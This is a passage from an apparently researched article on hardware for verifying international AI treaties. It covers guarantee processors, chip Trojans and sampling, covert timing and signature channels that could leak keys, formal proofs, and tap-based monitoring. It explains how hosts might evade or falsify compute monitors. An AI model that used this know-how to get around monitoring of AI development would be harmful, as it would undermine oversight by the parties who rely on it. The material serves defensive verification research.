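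Avoiding look-alikes doesn't help against altered doping. Special electron-microscope techniques can make dopants visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting good images of a whole chip this way would be expensive and difficult. Images from the back also don't show the upper layers of wiring. To check those, an inspector has to remove the layers one at a time, and a modern chip can have up to 100. Baker and colleagues suggest taking many copies of the chip, grinding each to a different depth and scanning them all at the same time. An inspector could also scan only the parts that matter for security. Those should include the permanent memory that holds the chip's first start-up program, because a malicious start-up program could hide itself from later software checks.

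Even with perfect images, someone has to work back from them to the design. Baker and colleagues list checking whether a scan of a chip matches its HDL code as an open problem.

### Inspection that leaves the chip working

An inspector would prefer to examine every chip and leave it usable, which infrared light makes partly possible. In 2023 Andrew "bunnie" Huang described a way to inspect chips with infrared after they have been mounted in a device. The light's wavelength is about 1,000 nanometres, many times the size of the features on the chips in Puschner's study, so the image is too coarse to show a change to one gate. It could reveal that a large block is missing or out of place.

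X-ray imaging can show much finer three-dimensional detail without destroying the chip, but Dorschel and colleagues note that it has so far required a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. They also mention proposals to build optical markers into the standard cells, or into the filler cells that occupy unused space. An attacker who replaced a marked filler cell with something like A2 would then disturb a pattern visible under a microscope.

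### How many chips to destroy

Until such methods improve, the inspector has to destroy a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Aarne and Petrie suggest a rate of about 1 in 1,000 for guarantee processors. Each altered chip then has a probability of 0.999 of escaping the sample. If there are n altered chips, all of them escape with probability 0.999ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one is

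1 − 0.999ⁿ.

Aarne and Petrie give this formula in a footnote but mislabel it as the chance of catching none. Their example, a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000, is correct. The last column below shows the proportion of all chips the inspector would have to destroy for a 95% chance of detection.

| Altered chips | Chance of catching at least one at 1 in 1,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
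|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 10 | 1% | 26% |
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

The result depends on the number of altered chips and hardly at all on the total number of chips. Sampling therefore works well against an altered mask, which affects every chip made with it, but poorly against someone who slips a few altered chips into a large shipment.

These figures also assume that the examination always recognises an altered chip. If every altered chip contains the same change and the examination can't detect it, a larger sample doesn't help. Aarne and Petrie propose to save money by imaging only some of the sampled chips in detail. If inspectors imaged one in ten, the effective sampling rate for a Trojan that only imaging can detect would be 1 in 10,000, and the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips would fall from 63% to about 10%.

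How much this matters depends on what the chips are meant to prevent. Sampling would probably expose some of the many altered chips needed to train a large model in secret. But Aarne and Petrie think a few altered chips would be enough to violate rules on deploying or fine-tuning a model, and stealing a model might take only one, which a sample of 1 in 1,000 chips would almost certainly miss.

Aarne and Petrie would also give each customer a random assortment of chips, so that an attacker couldn't buy up a compromised batch. If 1,000 chips in a million were altered, a data centre that received 10,000 at random would get ten altered chips on average. Ten chips are far too few for secret training but still enough to steal a model.

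### Denying the factory a target

Both states could instead use a reprogrammable chip, like those on which researchers ran many of the prototypes described earlier. Its general-purpose logic blocks take on a design only when someone loads a configuration file. Nobody at the factory would know which block will hold the privilege flag or the signing key, and the two states could choose the arrangement at random after delivery. This would make a targeted Trojan like the one for Ibex much harder to plan.

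Using a reprogrammable chip would move the risk elsewhere. The chip has fixed circuits that load the configuration, and a Trojan in them could affect any design. The states would also have to check the software that produces the configuration file, prevent anyone from replacing the file later, and guard against optical probing of the kind used on AMD's older chips. A design also runs more slowly and takes up more silicon on a reprogrammable chip than on a dedicated one.

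### Two chips from rival makers

Aarne and Petrie describe another arrangement for two blocs that don't trust each other. Each bloc designs and makes its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and all data passes through both processors. If the processors' outputs differ, the device locks. OpenTitan compares the outputs of paired Ibex cores in a similar way to detect faults, but both cores come from the same maker, so a Trojan could be in both.

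If two rival blocs each made one of the chips, a false report would get out only if both chips produced the same one. Countries outside the blocs could also rely on the device if they believed the blocs weren't colluding. Aarne and Petrie expect the duplication to raise costs somewhat. As an example of a tolerable increase, they give a rise in the security overhead from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

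The arrangement protects integrity better than confidentiality. Both chips handle the host's secrets, and a Trojan in either one could leak them by radio or through its power consumption without changing its output. If the device releases a report as soon as both chips have finished, the slower chip could also encode a secret in its delay, so the device should release reports at fixed times.

Random numbers are a separate problem because two generators give different results even when both work properly. The chips could combine a number from each, which would be unpredictable if either generator worked properly, provided neither chip could receive the other's number before fixing its own. Either bloc could also shut down the other's accelerators by making its own chip produce a different output. The circuit that compares the outputs needs protection that both sides trust, so Aarne and Petrie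 suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc.

For equipment that the inspector owns, Baker and colleagues suggest the simpler method of buying devices from several suppliers, running the same computation on each and looking for differences.

### Watching the factory

Supervised production deals with the small numbers of altered chips that sampling would miss. Aarne and Petrie's proposal would lock the factory's machines to the agreed design, so making anything else would need permission from an international body. Cameras and resident staff from each bloc would watch the production lines. A different organisation would test every chip, and chips from each line would go to randomly chosen test sites. The chips would travel between sites in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.

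Dorschel and colleagues add some inexpensive precautions for the files, such as authenticating the layout when the designer submits it and logging every later change. An inspector could then compare the factory's copy with the one that passed the equivalence and layout checks.

To succeed, an attacker would have to alter several machines unnoticed, steer the altered chips to a test site under the attacker's control, and then escape the final sample. Aarne and Petrie consider this extremely difficult even for a few chips, and expect attackers to look for an easier route, but nobody has built the system. They would test it by having intelligence agencies and other specialists try to compromise the production process, with rewards for those who succeed.

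Supervision also depends on whether the guarantee processor is on the accelerator's die or on a separate chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that if the two share a die, the same masks produce both, so nobody can divert accelerators before the guarantee processor is added. A separate chip is easier to leave out or bypass, but its makers could choose an older manufacturing process whose cells are easy to tell apart. The accelerator's die needs a far more advanced process, and Dorschel and colleagues predict that look-alike cells become more common as features shrink, although they have examined only one library as small as 28 nanometres.

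Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator also makes outside audits harder. Petrie and Aarne suggest confining it to a separate block with a published design, which an inspector could scan without seeing the rest of the accelerator. But the scan would have to include the block's connections. Baker and colleagues warn that a genuine security component can still be a decoy, with no real control over the chip around it.

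## Could rival states rely on such proofs to verify a treaty?

Even if two states have satisfied themselves that the chips in a data centre match the design they both examined, they still have to agree on what to prove about that design, which depends on the chip's job. The most detailed proposal for such a chip comes from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs.

### The guarantee processor

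*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the flexHEG, in which a secure enclosure holds an AI accelerator, its memory and a small extra chip called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and everything outside the enclosure. It can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction, as well as some of the accelerator's internal state. It checks compliance with the agreed rules inside the enclosure and signs a short statement, such as "this model was trained with fewer than X operations", so the underlying data never has to leave. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can exchange encrypted messages to add up their counts over a whole data centre.

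The proposal is meant to replace a trusted third party who could inspect both states' data centres and announce only whether they kept the rules. Rival powers are unlikely to find a third party they both trust. In a stricter version, the guarantee processor also enforces the rules, for example by stopping a training run that lacks a valid licence.

Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for the guarantee processor. It needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, and cryptography that doesn't leak secrets through timing or power use. It must accept new software only from authorised parties, and people who trust neither its designer nor its manufacturer must be able to audit it. It could also replace the network card that connects each server to the others.

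### Two fears as theorems

A simple treaty rule might allow a data centre at most L training operations a day. Once a day, the chip would send either "within the limit" or "over the limit".

The host fears a spy. Let s stand for the host's secrets, including its models, data, programs and the exact number of operations, and let V(s) be the verdict those secrets deserve. Let p be everything the inspector knows or controls, such as the date and any commands sent to the chip. O is every signal that leaves the chip, together with the clock cycle in which it leaves. The host's theorem is

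O(p, s) = O(p, s′) whenever V(s) = V(s′).

A workload that uses 30% of the limit and one that uses 90% must therefore look identical from outside. The equation holds for every p, so no command lets the inspector learn more than the verdict.

The limit L has to be fixed in advance. If the inspector could choose a new L for each question, 20 answers about the same day would narrow the count to about a millionth of its original range.

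The inspector fears a lie. Let m stand for the chip's measurements and h for everything else the host controls, including commands, other software and network traffic. If D(m, h) is the verdict the chip sends, the host can't influence it except through the measured facts when

D(m, h) = D(m, h′) for all m, h and h′.

Unfortunately, a chip that always reports "within the limit" satisfies both theorems. It reveals nothing, and the host can't change its answer. The inspector therefore needs the stronger statement

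D(m, h) = R(m) for all m and h,

where R is the treaty's rule written as a formula. This includes the previous equation, because h doesn't appear on the right-hand side.

Neither theorem guarantees that the chip will send anything. The host can always cut the power, so the treaty would have to make a missing report grounds for an inspection. The inspector also needs a cryptographic argument that nobody without the chip's key can forge its signature.

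Researchers have already proved theorems much like these for a small device. The certificate signer that Athalye and colleagues verified returns the outputs defined by its 40-line specification and reveals nothing else on its wires in any clock cycle. But the signer only receives commands and replies to them, whereas a guarantee processor has to check a huge stream of data from an accelerator that may be adversarial.

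### Ten hidden bits a day

Suppose the treaty requires one verdict a day but doesn't set a time. A malicious chip could divide the day into 1,024 (2¹⁰) slots of about 84 seconds and use ten bits of a secret to pick the slot in which it sends the verdict. The verdict would be true and correctly signed, but anyone who knew the scheme could read those ten bits from its arrival time.

At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in 26 days. With slots of one millisecond, each verdict carries about 26 bits and the key leaks in ten days. The channel is far too slow to leak a large model directly. Even 100,000 chips, each leaking ten bits a day, would need more than 20,000 years to send a terabyte. But a spy who already has an encrypted copy of the model needs only the key to read it.

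The host's theorem excludes this trick because O records when each signal leaves. To satisfy the theorem, the chip can finish its calculation early and send the verdict at a fixed time each day. The theorem doesn't cover timing variations smaller than a clock cycle or changes in the shape of the signal. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, proposes a monitoring system for existing data centres that handles both outside the chip. The forum version suggests that the host pass each outgoing message through its own relay, which turns the light in the fibre into an electrical signal and back, then sends it on in batches or at random times. The inspector gets a copy of the relayed signal to confirm that the host hasn't changed the message.

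A device can also leak information by failing. If it deliberately produces wrong results on some days so that the message is withheld, each day carries one bit. Cankaya's draft therefore calls for an agreed limit on such faults. If the states allowed at most three unexplained failures a year, for example, the pattern of failures could carry about 23 bits a year instead of 365.

### The signature that could name a silo

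Treaty designers have met this problem before. *The History of Subliminal Channels* (1998), by Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, describes a system the US government was considering in 1978. It would have let the Soviet Union check how many of 1,000 silos held Minuteman missiles without learning which ones, and it depended on digitally signed messages that each side could trust. Simmons realised that the cryptography left room for hidden bits in messages that looked genuine. Ten bits are enough to number 1,000 silos, so the messages could have revealed which silos held missiles. He named such a hidden path a subliminal channel.

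Many modern signature schemes have the same weakness, because the signer picks a fresh random number each time and any choice gives a valid signature. A malicious guarantee processor could sign the same verdict repeatedly, about 1,024 times on average, until ten particular bits of the signature matched ten bits of the secret, and then send that signature at the scheduled time.

Designers can prevent this by making the chip calculate the number with a fixed rule, as Athalye and colleagues' signer does from a stored key and a counter. In many schemes an outsider can't tell from the signature whether the chip followed the rule, because checking requires the secret key. A proof about the circuit can settle the question, because the two runs in the host's theorem share a signing key and counter. If the host's secrets influence the signature, the runs produce different signatures and the proof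 fails.

### Barriers for warhead inspectors

Inspectors who check the dismantling of nuclear weapons have a task similar to a guarantee processor's. They must confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning what it contains or in what amounts. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) explains that states treat this information as a military secret, and that many people think the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its disclosure. An information barrier is a device that takes the sensitive measurement and shows only the agreed result, often as a green or red light.

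From 2007, British and Norwegian specialists designed an information barrier together to test whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in inspecting nuclear warheads. The barrier measured gamma rays to check for plutonium of a suitable kind. Designing it together gave both sides a reason to trust the plans, but each still had to worry that the other had altered the finished device. One common remedy is to build several copies and let the inspector pick one to use and another to take apart.

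In *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser instead based trust on the hardware's age and simplicity. They built an information barrier using the 6502, an eight-bit processor from 1975 found in early Apple and Commodore computers. Its designers are very unlikely to have planned a backdoor for a warhead inspection more than 40 years later, and it has only a few thousand transistors, so people can realistically examine all of them. The argument depends on getting genuine old chips, because someone could make an altered copy today.

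Other researchers avoid digital logic. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of concept built from separate analogue components. Earlier versions of the method recorded a complete neutron spectrum, which reveals a lot about a warhead. The new circuit counts only the neutrons in a few chosen energy ranges and never collects the rest of the spectrum.

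*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) applies fuzzing to a demonstration gamma-ray detector connected to a small Linux computer to check for signs of interference. Fuzzing can expose tampering but can't rule it out.

According to Cankaya's draft, arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust and have failed with anything beyond extremely minimal chips. That record is discouraging, but the barriers described here gained trust mainly through simplicity, age and inspection rather than proofs of secrecy. A guarantee processor could not be as simple, because a modern network card for AI servers handles up to 100 billion bytes per second, while the 6502 ran at about one million cycles per second.

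### Why a proof might suit rivals

A proof can let states trust a circuit that is too complex to understand at a glance. Each state can recheck the proof on its own computers, as with proof-carrying hardware, without trusting whoever wrote it. A reviewer reading the code has to recognise every backdoor, however well disguised, whereas the host's theorem rules out every backdoor that would change a signal in O. A proof would also let the states publish the design, because the security of a proved circuit shouldn't depend on keeping its workings secret.

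### Who writes the specification?

The two states could check every step of a proof and still disagree about what it should prove, or agree on a rule with a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator with two fixed constants in its formula. Whoever chose the constants could have kept a related number that would let them predict the generator's future output. A chip that followed the formula exactly could be proven correct, and whoever held that number could still predict its output.

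One proposal is for both sides to justify every design choice, so that nobody can insert a constant without explaining where it came from. This would make a hidden weakness harder to introduce, but it relies on experts to recognise a bad explanation.

People can also misread a theorem, and a method from a recent hardware project could help with this. In Hickey's *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), AI agents supplied each theorem with a "certificate" that restates the specification in simpler terms. Lean then checks that the original theorem implies the restatement. A reader who understands only the simple version may miss part of what the theorem guarantees but won't believe more than it proves. In a treaty, each state could write its own restatement and demand a proof that the common theorem implies it. If a state had read too much into the theorem, that proof would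 be impossible.

No proof can show whether the states chose a good rule. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors can establish that training a model took fewer than X operations, someone still has to work out whether that limit reduces the danger.

### A designer neither side can trust

Most hardware security research assumes that the chip's designer is trustworthy but the factory may not be. Baker and colleagues consider what changes if the designer may be working for one of the states. A theorem about the RTL addresses backdoors in the circuit, but it doesn't cover the other powers a designer usually has.

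A designer who keeps the right to sign firmware can install a new program after everyone has checked the old one. Baker and colleagues propose revoking the designer's keys, and key revocation is a standard feature of cryptographic systems.

The designer also supplies the reference values for attestation, which are the hashes that correct firmware should produce. If a reference is false, a corrupted device will look correct. The two states could instead work together to emulate a proper start-up and calculate the reference themselves.

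Another risk is that the designer understates an accelerator's speed. If it performs twice as many operations per second as declared, a host could account for every hour of its use and still do twice the declared work. To check the speed, inspectors could compare the accelerator with known devices, or work it out from scans of the chip and measurements of its clock.

### Every update needs a proof

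A guarantee processor can't run the same program forever, because rules change and people find security flaws. Petrie and colleagues suggest it might have to install new firmware about every three months, and disable the accelerator if it doesn't.

A single proof about the update mechanism could assure the states, for the life of the chip, that the stored program changes only after the chip receives valid signatures from all the required parties. But the host's and inspector's theorems also depend on the program. Each new version could invalidate them, so neither state should sign an update without rechecking both.

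Those proofs would have to be ready quickly. AI agents repaired the xv6 proof within hours after changes to the code, which is encouraging, but that proof didn't cover secrecy or timing. *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (2026), which applies automatic tools to the firmware behind Intel's TDX, explains that such code is hard to verify because it depends closely on the hardware, uses unusual coding techniques, and has few public examples to learn from. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded experiment to see whether AI can speed up verification. The target is about 1,200 lines of Linux code that set up connections for WireGuard, a widely used program for private networking.

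Compulsory updates also create a political problem. If every update needs both states' signatures and the accelerators stop working without updates, either state can shut down the other's data centres by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie consider letting updates last longer when states disagree, and having the chips fall back on a baseline set of rules. Each of these would need its own theorem, since a host might start a dispute to keep using firmware with a known flaw.

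### Measurements the chip cannot check

The inspector's theorem takes the measurements, m, as given. It shows that the host can't change the verdict once m is fixed, but it doesn't show that m describes what the accelerator did. For example, an operation count that the accelerator supplies is only as reliable as the accelerator. A guarantee processor in a spare expansion slot could read the accelerator's memory directly, but the data would pass through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne note that a sophisticated host might be able to falsify it on the way.

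True measurements can also mislead. Baker and colleagues describe a host that disguises its real model or training data as harmless input or output. Another host might add accelerators that keep no records to a cluster where the rest keep them. Ideally, an inspector could confirm from a cluster's traffic that it ran only the declared program, but Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem.

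Petrie and Aarne have several partial answers. In their Interlock design, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor or a buffer it can read, so the host can't send the accelerator work by another route. Comparing several kinds of measurement would force the host to falsify them all consistently. Power consumption is especially useful because it is hard to fake without changing the hardware. The guarantee processor could also repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations and compare the results.

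This applies only to accelerators that have guarantee processors. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and people who track chip sales would have to find any secret data centre full of accelerators without them.

### A factor of 100,000

Repeating even a sample of an accelerator's work takes a lot of computing power. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be able to double-check one streaming multiprocessor, the basic computing unit of an Nvidia accelerator. They count 192 of these on a Blackwell chip, so the guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

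A Blackwell accelerator can perform roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the guarantee processor's share is about 10¹³ operations per second. Ibex and the other small processors with the strongest proofs complete at most one instruction per clock cycle, or 10⁸ per second at 100 MHz, which is about 100,000 times too slow. With a clock ten times faster, they would still be about 10,000 times too slow. Ibex also lacks the floating-point unit it would need to do this arithmetic efficiently.

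The shortfall in speed makes the inspector less likely to detect cheating. Suppose a guarantee processor of the desired speed rechecks one piece of work in 192, chosen at random. If the host falsifies 1,000 pieces, the chance that the processor misses them all is (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5%. A processor 100,000 times slower would recheck about one piece in 19 million and would almost certainly miss them all.

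Network traffic presents the same difficulty. At 100 MHz, a processor monitoring a link that carries 100 billion bytes per second must process 1,000 bytes per cycle, but Ibex handles four at a time.

The proof might not have to cover all the fast hardware. Cankaya's draft separates an "instructor", a very simple device that makes the security decisions, from an "executor", which can be an ordinary AI accelerator. The instructor gives the executor the inputs of a calculation but not the result that the host claimed, so the executor can't just repeat that result. The instructor then compares the executor's result with the claimed one.

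The same division could make the host's theorem easier to prove. Komodo's proof treats an enclave's program as an unknown function, and a proof about the instructor could treat the executor the same way. The executor would see the host's secrets, so it would have to communicate with the outside only through the instructor, which passes on only whether the results match. A malicious executor could still leak one bit by giving a wrong answer, and the states would have to count that answer against the limit on faults. The proof would not cover physical leaks from the executor.

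### Vet, design together or duplicate

Aarne and Petrie describe three ways for rival states to agree on a design. The quickest is to vet an existing one. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for roots of trust, and seL4 is an open-source microkernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Commercial security modules are less promising because their makers usually plan for weaker attackers than a foreign state, cut back on security testing to release products sooner, and build the security features into proprietary chips that other manufacturers can't easily copy.

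A state that suspects a subtle backdoor in any existing design may insist that the two sides develop a new design together. Joint development takes longer, but both sides see each decision as it is made. Aarne and Petrie consider it most important for the enclosure, which is harder to verify than the logic.

Duplication, which uses a chip from each bloc and checks that their outputs agree, requires less cooperation. Petrie and Aarne add that the system could follow the majority output of three processors, so that one faulty or malicious chip couldn't stop the accelerator. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's accelerators, since it would want them as strong as possible. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't have the blocs build each other's guarantee processors, because the bloc that made one could hide a flaw that lets it restrict its rival's chips.

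Proofs make vetting the logic more attractive. Once both states have checked a theorem about a circuit, it matters much less who designed the circuit. They would still have to write the theorem together, but judging by the signer's short specification, that is a smaller job than designing the hardware. A treaty's rules would be longer, and a list of what counts as AI training could be much longer, but negotiators and their advisers could at least read them.

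### Doing without a chip that both sides trust

Cankaya's draft recommends that researchers give very low priority to processors that two rival states can both trust, mainly because nobody can show that advanced silicon is free of Trojans. In the system it proposes instead, each state relies on its own devices, and the other state's devices check them.

Network taps copy and hash the traffic between a group of accelerators and the outside. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the host keeps the data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the host must bring the matching data into a sealed room inside its own facility. There, computers belonging to each state separately repeat the calculations and check them against the rules. The result leaves the room only if the computers agree.

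The host also receives a copy of everything the inspector's tap sends, and recalculates the hashes to check that the message contains nothing else. The copies come from optical splitters, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together. These splitters and some one-way links are the only parts that both states have to inspect and trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same kind of tap for all traffic entering and leaving a data centre.

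Proofs would have a smaller role here. Cankaya thinks only very simple, formally verified logic can resist every kind of software attack, so each state would want proofs about its own taps and instructors. These proofs would help a state protect its own equipment from a rival's attacks, which is easier than using proofs to trust equipment the rival made.

The sealed room needs constant supervision by guards, cameras and inspectors so that nobody bypasses a tap or carries data out. FlexHEGs are supposed to need less supervision once their enclosures are in place, but they depend on better enclosures and more trustworthy silicon than anyone has yet demonstrated. Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy within weeks or months, and that timeline is a strong reason to avoid new chips.

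### Prototypes and predictions in 2026

No prototype of treaty hardware appears to come with a proof of either theorem. Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype that monitors an accelerator's power use. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that the engineering company Amodo built a different device in 2026 that limits the data flowing between trays of accelerators. The limit is meant to leave enough bandwidth for running a model but too little for training one across many machines.

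Nvidia's accelerators may contain the closest thing to a deployed example. According to Petrie and Aarne, each one reportedly has between 10 and 40 small RISC-V processors, some of which manage the chip and can access all its memory. They write that the security logic on these processors "appears to be formally verified". The remark is second-hand and cautious, and it leaves out what property Nvidia proved and whether the proof covers timing. A rival state couldn't rely on the proof without the theorem, the code and permission to rerun it.

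Hickey's project, though unrelated to treaties, shows how little time and labour one person now needs to produce some verified hardware. In five weeks Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed AI agents that designed a small RISC-V chip and submitted it to Tiny Tapeout, a service that manufactures small designs for the public. In the version submitted on 10 August 2026, 288 of the 902 flip-flops came from descriptions checked in Lean. The other 614, which hold most of the chip's state, came from RTL that the agents wrote. Automatic equivalence checks connected the Verilog to the netlist.

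RAND's more ambitious *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres that use one-way links and formally verified protocols to protect AI models from the most capable states, and says that organisations could build them today with proven technology. But these data centres are designed for an owner defending against outsiders, and under a treaty the owner would also be the party most suspected of breaking it.

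Predictions about treaty hardware are more cautious. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of flexHEG is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. If manufacturers had to build the mechanism into new accelerators, Petrie and Aarne estimate that the new accelerators would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to replace older ones at the frontier of AI development.

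Scher and Thiergart of MIRI thought in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing accelerators. They expected most of the technical mechanisms they reviewed to need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still classed flexHEG-based claims as "requires R&D".

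Baker and colleagues at RAND found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect states to be able to get around both on-chip and off-chip monitoring until there is substantial progress. They describe formal verification as labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex systems, though AI may reduce the work involved. Funding has been small for a problem of this size, with $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms in general.

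The RAND group therefore treats monitoring hardware as one of several sources of evidence, alongside whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, in some cases using existing hardware. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require the host to switch the accelerators off where no method gives enough assurance, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.
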